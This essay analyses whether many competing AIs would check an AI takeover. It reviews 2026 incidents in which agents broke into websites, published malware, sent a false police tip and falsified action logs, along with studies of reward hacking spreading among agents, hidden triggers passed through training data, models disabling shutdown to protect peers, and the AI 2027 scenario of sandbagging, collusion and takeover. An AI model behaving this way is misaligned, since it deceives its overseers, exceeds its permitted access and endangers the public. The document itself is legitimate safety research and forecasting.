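Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a less serious group of incidents, in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In one case, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small model was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only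 when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay unacceptable, though the delay was actually 81 days.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
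|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's earliest known break-in | January | Anthropic, August or soon after | about 7 months |
| Three later break-ins by Claude | April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | up to about 3 months |
| Unauthorised messages among OpenAI's agents | 12 May | OpenAI, fully by 20 July | 69 days |
| Commands run on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | at most 5 days |
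| The same | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | Police, told by Anthropic on 7 October | 81 days |

Anthropic began searching two days after a rival's announcement and took only about a day to find three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Automatic checks can be faster. In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious software package, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, though 15 real systems had already run it. If companies checked their models' activity continuously, most of these delays in detection could shrink to hours.

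The incidents may still give too hopeful a picture, because they include only the cases that somebody eventually found, and the AIs in them were mostly not trying to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The experiments were small, and every agent whose reasoning they saw on the subject wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer. But people rely on the same records, so falsifying them could mislead people too. Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents could read credentials belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool, which could have helped an AI that wanted to stay hidden.

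### Whether defence comes before the first harm

Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defences in time even if they have the technology. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he addressed people who expect gradual progress to keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of "AI-induced psychosis", the delusions that long chatbot conversations seem to cause or worsen in some users, and asked, "Why was it not *already* built, beforehand?" He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in fast defences.

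Later events mostly fit this objection. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had trained its model to respond better to signs of psychosis and mania. This came some months after the first widely reported cases. The American government ordered a pause in funding for the most dangerous virus research in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. The PHP flaw and the warnings at OpenAI show the same problem on a smaller scale.

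Defenders have sometimes prepared for a threat before it arrived. Cryptographers prepared for quantum computers in advance, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders before releasing a model of its class to the public. In both cases, experts could describe the threat precisely beforehand, and some organisation saw it as its job to respond. By contrast, hardly anyone had predicted that chatbots would encourage delusions. An AI takeover attempt could resemble either kind of case. Companies can prepare for an AI breaking into their networks because they already know it might happen, but they can't prepare in the same way for a method that only a more capable AI would think of.

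The main reply to Yudkowsky is that AI will speed up defence too. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the landscape with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival AI could prepare against any particular attack quickly enough, but he feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would still lose, because the stronger AI could find another attack or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months.

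Davidson, in the same discussion, thought six months would be a small delay compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure. This is a good answer if the attacker also has to build something large, such as an army of robots. It is much weaker for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, where the attacker may be able to act within days while the defenders need years to replace devices or install filters.

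So far, AI has sped up some parts of defence far more than others. It finds thousands of flaws and can search millions of transcripts for misbehaviour, but Anthropic still had to check findings by hand, and website operators had to work out what software they ran. As AI becomes more reliable, it will probably take over more of the checking and repair, which would shorten *H* considerably for ordinary software. Clinical trials and construction will be harder to speed up.

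Another reply is that the damage has been small. Nobody had reported mass attacks through PHP in the first days after the fixes, and a spam filter was enough to stop the false tip. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. If the first harm from each new kind of AI is this limited, defences introduced soon afterwards may be good enough.

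This reply relies on incidents in which the attackers were limited. The most capable AIs were trying to pass tests, and human criminals mostly had to use weaker or more restricted models. No case involved unprepared defenders facing an AI that was well ahead of their own and determined to keep control. Yudkowsky worries that nobody would be left able to learn from the first such case. The 2026 record does show that AIs misbehave visibly well before they can take over, as supporters of the crowded-world argument predicted. It gives less support to their expectation that institutions will act on the first sign of misbehaviour.

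### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will have much longer to adapt than such arguments assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

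If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies and governments will be slow to let AI run anything important, so a misaligned AI will start with less power and people will have time to correct its faults. They also expect AI to help defenders in computer security.

But an attacker can target organisations that don't use AI. A hospital without AI still has networked computers, and the caution that keeps it from using AI for diagnosis may also keep it from using AI to defend its network. Slow adoption therefore protects people from the AIs they would have put in charge, but leaves them more exposed to an AI that breaks in from outside.

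The delay adds to the gap between developers. Suppose a hospital buys its security AI from a company two months behind the leader and takes a year to install each new version. Its defences are 14 months behind the leader. In the first version of the previous section's model, with 200 hidden flaws, the leader's AI could find about 102 that the hospital's AI had missed, compared with about 20 if the hospital installed new versions immediately. Automatic updates and security services run by outside companies can remove much of that year's delay because the hospital doesn't have to do the work itself, but they help less with equipment that nobody can update remotely, such as an old infusion pump.

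## Experiments on whether AI systems check or copy one another

A hospital that promptly installs an AI nearly as capable as the attacker still relies on that AI to notice an attack and resist it. The fifth premise of the crowded-world argument is that enough of the other AIs do not join the attacker. But an AI that does not join can still fail to help the defenders if it makes the same mistakes as all the other AIs, so the number of independent AIs matters more than the total number.

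### How many independent AIs there are

Copies of one model behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started building a game together. Eighteen of them gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time.

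Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI inspector may therefore be too lenient with an AI that makes similar mistakes.

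Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted such overlaps into an effective number of judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than two. Adding five weak open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weak models made different mistakes. Defenders may therefore want to keep some older or weaker AIs as extra guards.

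In an earlier illustration, three independent monitors each had a two-thirds chance of working, which gave a 96 per cent chance that at least one would work. If the monitors instead all succeed or fail together 56 per cent of the time and are independent otherwise, their correlation is 0.56 and the chance that at least one works falls to about 80 per cent.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once, which matters because an attacker would look for these shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with about 2.3 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations.

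Mistakes in answer keys may explain some of the overlap in errors. When a key is wrong, all the good models will seem to make the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors of very accurate models. But faulty keys are less likely to explain the result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested models from three companies on forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

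Defenders can reduce shared failures by choosing models that differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a text-compression program to measure how differently 38 models write. After accounting for chance, the pairs that wrote most differently failed together about half as much as the pairs that wrote most alike.

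All these tests measure mistakes, and two AIs that make the same mistakes may have different goals. Shared blind spots make defenders more likely to miss an attack, but they are weak evidence about whether the defenders' AIs would help the attacker.

### Traits passed on through training data

AIs could come to share goals or habits if one learns from another's output. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seems unrelated to it.

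In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a model, the teacher, so that it always tried to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They had the teacher write 100,000 sequences of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on them. Students trained this way tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on an unaltered teacher's numbers cheated no more than the original did.

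A hidden rule can spread in the same way. The researchers taught another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. Because the training data contained only numbers, a company filtering it for anything suspicious would not have found the rule.

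In these experiments, the teacher and student started as the same model. Transfer between different models is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used number sequences to pass on a preference for an animal between small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every untreated student in 97 per cent of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, it did so in 14 per cent of runs, typically by 2.5 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from another Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats as its favourite in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a Llama model trained on such numbers did so in only a few per cent.

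A company that trains each model on the outputs of a close relative could therefore pass a hidden trait down through a whole family. The risk is probably lower for the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of training on Claude's answers, since they start from different models. They also don't usually see the probabilities Claude assigns to each word, the kind of data Dubiński and colleagues used to train their chess students. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through ordinary text, which is what these companies collect.

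### Cheating that spreads among agents

AIs can also influence one another while they work, without any training. The largest test of this is in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with the predictions and analysis fixed in advance. The agents ran on six frontier models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about 80 per cent of them ran on just one, GPT-5.6 Luna.

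Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. In most of the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

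| What GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

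Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

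The agents seem to have treated a cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But agents could also learn from a cheat how to pass the test, which may be why many copied one even after a reviewer had rejected it.

The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

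In the networks, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The 94 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many AIs would join a takeover. Vaid's agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and the record suggested that their employer would accept the result. An AI that joined a takeover would be breaking much more serious rules against the wishes of the people it worked for, and would have to continue even when those people tried to stop it.

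The study shows that testing an AI alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. An attacker that controlled a shared record could make harmful steps look like approved practice, and other AIs might help with a takeover without wanting one. Something similar happened in the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the OpenAI agents involved were only looking for ways to cheat on a test.

### AIs that warn about or report one another

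Honest agents can also influence the group. In one of Vaid's experiments, an unlabelled record contained one cheater, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid supplied the warnings, so the experiment shows that AIs respond to warnings but not how often AIs would give warnings themselves.

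In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested whether AIs would report a colleague without being asked. They put 1,260 agents, running on seven models, into 420 teams of three and gave them similar impossible tasks. A scripted fourth member admitted to cheating, described reporting the problem honestly, or said nothing.

When the fourth member admitted to cheating, agents running on the two Claude models told the user about it in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports. Agents running on the other five models did so in 0 to 20 per cent. Those running on one of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the chat message containing the admission. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat raised the overall reporting rate only from 29 to 31 per cent.

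The Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. If this pattern holds in more serious cases, the AIs most likely to refuse an attacker's invitation would also be the most likely to expose it. A defender who used only the other models would have far less protection. But the ranking may not be stable. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

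Agents copied honesty as well as cheating. Across all the models, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated when the fourth member was silent. The rate rose to 66.2 per cent when that member admitted to cheating and fell to 55.7 per cent when it had been honest. The averages are close together because several models almost always or never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more open to influence, and its rates in the same three cases were 78, 98 and 45 per cent.

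Stronger models may also be harder to deceive. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, so it had to notice the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still got about 85 per cent of its decisions right, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

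In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes acted to save another model from being shut down, though nobody had told them to. Some disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's parameters to another server.

This behavior may reflect a general reluctance to harm a colleague rather than solidarity among AIs. *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive* replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human at least as strongly as the AI. That makes an alliance of AIs against humans a less likely explanation, but an AI that won't report a colleague is still poorly suited to monitoring other AIs.

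### Whether misaligned AIs would bargain or fight

All these experiments involve AIs whose behaviour depends mainly on training and circumstances. More capable AIs with goals of their own might decide strategically whether to help an attacker. The researcher Lukas Finnveden has suggested that misaligned AIs might bargain with each other against humans. They would not need the same goals, as long as each expected to get more from a joint takeover than from continuing to obey.

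Suppose an AI expects to get 5 per cent of what it wants if humans stay in charge. If it and one partner have a 60 per cent chance of taking over and would split the gains equally, its expected share is 30 per cent, so it has a strong reason to join. If ten AIs in total would split the gains equally, with the same chance of success, its expected share falls to 6 per cent. A modest reward for exposing the plot could then persuade it not to join.

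A large conspiracy is also harder to keep secret if its members decide independently. If 50 AIs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of informing on the others, the chance that none does is about 8 per cent. If the 50 are copies that all make the same decision, that chance is 95 per cent.

The partners would also have to trust one another after winning, when the strongest could take everything. Human allies have the same problem, but AIs might be able to inspect each other's code or build a joint successor that serves all their goals, as the AIs do in the scenario *AI 2027*.

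According to the "battle royale" argument, rival AIs will fight instead. Besides the motive to rebel too soon, described earlier, each AI has reason to expose or sabotage its rivals before one of them takes over.

One early rebellion would probably fail, but several could be dangerous. If ten AIs each rebelled with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If defenders learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chances, that figure would fall to about 19 per cent. The argument therefore depends on defenders responding quickly, which they often failed to do in 2026.

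In Anthropic's experiments, AI systems sometimes fought and sometimes bargained. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They quickly began to sabotage one another, locking accounts and disguising malicious code as a rival's work. Copies of one model can evidently become rivals if people give them conflicting tasks.

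Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first locked the others out. This is some evidence that more capable AIs will be better at making peace, though Anthropic did not find that more capable models were always better at it. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to settle the matter, which misaligned AIs would have no reason to do.

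AI agents competing to sell the same product agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could communicate privately. When they couldn't, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. But sellers meet again every round and can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. The winners of a takeover might never need one another again, so a deal between them would be harder to enforce.

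### Losing control without an attacker

Humans could also lose control without a conspiracy or rebellion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. No agent was trying to bring the system down, but each sent requests many times a second to get its own work done. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

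Something similar could happen to whole institutions, much more slowly. A bank that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Once most banks have switched, their staff may no longer understand the decisions well enough to overrule them, even if they still have the legal right to. Anthropic expects that where agents are faster or cheaper than people, some institutions will end up with only agents.

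A crowded world strengthens this pressure, because each company or country has more competitors to keep up with. AIs that watch one another for attacks would not prevent it, since every AI may be doing what its owner asked. This closely resembles the gradual transfer of control that Barnett expected.

A gradual loss of control gives people more time to respond than an attack does. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments can require human approval for some decisions and see how well the rules work. But each government may hesitate to act alone, because the rules would burden its own companies but not their foreign competitors.

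## Scenarios and forecasts of a takeover attempt among many AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional timeline of how a fast speedup, a small lead, slow defences and AIs that bargain with one another could all come together within a few years. It has two endings, which split in October 2027. Humanity survives in one, and AIs take over and kill almost everyone in the other.

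### The takeover in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, the story's leading company, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. This multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 by August and 50 in September. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August China's main developer, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain.

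OpenBrain's September model, Agent-4, wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it regards honesty as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older model, Agent-3, notices that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, partly because DeepCent is so close behind.

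Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. China's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans. They persuade their governments to build weapons and robot factories, and later to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

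The crowded-world argument would expect something to stop the AIs at several points.

| Date | What should stop the AIs | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 onwards | People prepare after evaluators find that an OpenBrain model could help amateurs make a biological weapon | The story describes no such preparations |
| September 2027 | Rivals have nearly equal AIs | DeepCent is two months behind, which is now a large margin |
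| September–October 2027 | Weaker AIs detect the stronger one's plans | Agent-3 does, but the committee keeps using Agent-4 |
| 2028 | A rival AI exposes the attacker | The rival makes a deal with it |
| 2029 | Two powerful AIs keep each other in check | A joint successor replaces both |

The scenario assumes that algorithms and compute have each supplied about half of past progress. A multiplier of 25 to 50 for algorithms therefore makes overall progress roughly 13 to 25 times as fast as usual. Over August and September, OpenBrain makes about three years of ordinary progress, more than the 24-month margin that was decisive in the earlier illustration. DeepCent's multiplier in August is only 10, so it would need almost five months to make the progress that OpenBrain makes in two.

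Two AIs have combined in the final attack, so it is not strictly a unilateral takeover. The scenario mainly challenges the fifth premise, that enough of the other AIs do not join the attacker.

### Buterin's biological defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argued that the scenario has the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario's infographic lists cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading, which should make people much harder to kill.

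Buterin proposed three layers of protection against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. With automatic tests, people would learn within hours that they were infected, and other devices would check the environment for unknown viruses. New treatments would strengthen people's immune systems against natural and engineered diseases.

Buterin roughly estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, within his range of 10 to 20. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring this to 1 or less, so outbreaks would die out, but a 10-fold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread, though slowly.

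Quarantine's threefold reduction in transmission also depends on tests that can detect the disease. If an engineered virus evaded them, the other two layers would cut transmission only sixfold, and each person with a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three others. Clean air is the most dependable part of the plan, because filters work even if nobody has identified the virus.

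Buterin thought that, with the technology the scenario assumes for 2030, people might even have wearable devices that make and inject a treatment for any new infection. He acknowledged that the biological defences he described would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). But he doubted that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

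He hoped that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he did not claim that humans would win a biological war. The scenario gives this some support. Agent-5 decides against an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. But it then waits until it is stronger, so deterrence would have to keep working as the AI improved.

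### Defences against hacking and persuasion

Buterin's biological defences have three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security without all being controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable their systems by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin expected defenders to eventually win against hackers. Software developers with AIs that are very good at finding flaws or proving code correct can remove the flaws before releasing a program. He asked how powerful superintelligence could be if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human, couldn't produce secure code. Some flaws will remain because human intentions are hard to specify, and companies will tolerate others in unimportant software, but Buterin thought the systems that keep people alive could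 be made secure. He also wanted manufacturers to design hardware so that others could verify it.

This is a good argument about where computer security may end up. But Buterin accepted that in the short term, an attacker with the only superintelligent flaw-finder would find many flaws. His evidence for long-term improvement included a weak source, a trend line from an AI-written survey of error rates in code. The 2026 record also showed that finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it.

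To resist manipulation, Buterin wanted people to use a variety of information sources and to have their own AIs, running on their own devices and loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less intelligent. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for dubious links and rumours. Supplying everyone with their own AI would take a long time, so he suggested starting with politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

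Buterin argues convincingly that the world's second-strongest AI could do the work of installing the physical defences by 2030, but he assumes that this AI is on humanity's side.

### Whose AI builds the defences

Kokotajlo feared that a friendly rival six months behind would lose, and he also expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He imagined that in 2028 the leading companies would absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. In the scenario's other ending, the American government effectively shuts down the five next-largest AI projects and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent.

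In Kokotajlo's more hopeful case, several companies are within three months of the leader, which would help only if at least one had a trustworthy AI. DeepCent is never more than three months behind in late 2027, but its AI is also misaligned, so that AI becomes a partner in the takeover.

The AI researcher Abram Demski objected that AIs would develop all of Buterin's defensive technologies, and that the best AIs in the scenario are allied. Those AIs could fail to develop a defence that would stop the takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Demski also doubted that hundreds of companies would help much if they all trained their AIs with similar methods and data.

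Davidson replied that an AI holding back in this way might get caught. OpenBrain could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, ask human experts for theirs, and investigate any good idea the AI had missed. Kokotajlo thought an AI could easily avoid suspicion by working on many impressive defences and neglecting the few that mattered. He compared this to AI companies' failure to adopt reforms that outside experts would recommend, which hardly anyone takes as proof of bad intentions. He conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted defences, but he expected the company's leaders to trust it.

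Demski's objection is strongest for defences that people can't check for themselves, such as a wearable device that rewrites a person's immune response. It is weaker for air filters, which are already on sale and which anyone with a particle counter can test. Defences that people install before they depend on AI are also harder for an AI to sabotage at the design stage.

### Slow construction and a robot army

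Davidson thinks six months would matter little because physical construction is slow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, similarly distinguished how soon AI can do intellectual work from how soon it transforms the physical world. She suspected that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect the first to happen soon and the second to take a long time.

In *AI 2027*, the attacker also depends on construction. Its robot economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and somewhat faster with it. A rival that started six months later with the same resources and grew at the same rate would have about 70 per cent as many factories as the leader at any given time. If each doubling took only six months, the rival would have half as many. The leader's enormous advantage in software would therefore give it only a modest lead in industry, which supports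 Davidson's view of this scenario.

But people whose defences let them survive the first attack may still lose the war. Kokotajlo gave the example of France, which would still face an enormous army of robots and drones built in the United States and China even if superintelligent hackers couldn't break into its power grid. Finnveden suggested that governments could buy military AI from several companies, so that no single AI controlled all the weapons. This would help against one misaligned AI, but less if all the AIs were misaligned and willing to bargain (see the previous section).

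### What a scenario can test

Writing out a scenario with dates shows whether its parts are consistent. Buterin noted that the scenario's advanced medicine seemed to contradict its claim that people are defenceless. Kokotajlo answered that allied, misaligned AIs develop almost all of the new technology. That removes the contradiction, but it relies on a concentration of power that the takeover ending doesn't fully describe.

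Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative in which the misaligned AIs fail. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck because nobody would be able to build the loyal analysts before 2028, and by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried. Buterin's plan needs an answer to this, such as a company that builds the analysts early or a weaker AI that is good enough.

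*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, changes one assumption by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind going into 2027. If progress later reached the pace that *AI 2027* gives for September, a one-month lead would still equal about two years of ordinary progress. Companies would have to be within days or weeks of one another to stay as close as they are today.

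A scenario's consistency is only weak evidence that it is probable. Every added detail, such as a 6–4 vote or a dozen biological weapons, makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as written. For the same reason, showing that one method of attack would fail lowers the chance of a takeover only slightly if an AI has other methods. Demski thought a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any human could propose.

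Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story one of many possible futures. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he expected slower progress in about four cases out of five.

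Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75 per cent in July. These results test the scenario's early forecasts of AI progress, but not its account of how AIs and governments would behave in 2028.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Real progress can lag behind the scenario on the 2025 measures and still overtake it on this one, because AI's help with research grew so quickly in 2026.

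Their main forecast is of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

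The date depends on the method. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup. Those futures were very unlikely under the model, since even its most aggressive version had given such a speedup less than a 4 per cent chance by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues haven't established why the model was wrong.

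Changing one assumption can move the forecast by well over a year. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the forecast that separates two research skills: choosing ideas that still work at large scale, and judging whether better test results mean better performance in real use. The second is harder to train because feedback is slow and hard to measure. In this variant, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast.

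Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He reports that Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Christiano's warning shows that someone can accept the first premise of the crowded-world argument and still doubt that the world will be ready.

### The time left for defence

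Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when people can no longer change the outcome from the later moment when AIs are visibly in charge or everyone is dead. In *AI 2027*, the biological attack comes three years after evaluators warn that AI could help make such weapons, which is longer than it took to give half the world a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. But people probably have no plausible chance of keeping control after December 2027, only five months after the warning. Defences that rely on the national government would have to be well under way by then.

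In the scenario, this point comes about three months after the first superhuman AI researcher. Adding three months to the dates from the group's various methods would give people roughly 5 to 22 months from December 2026. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in many possible futures, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, but most of the physical defences described earlier have taken longer.

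Anthropic has tried to gain time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

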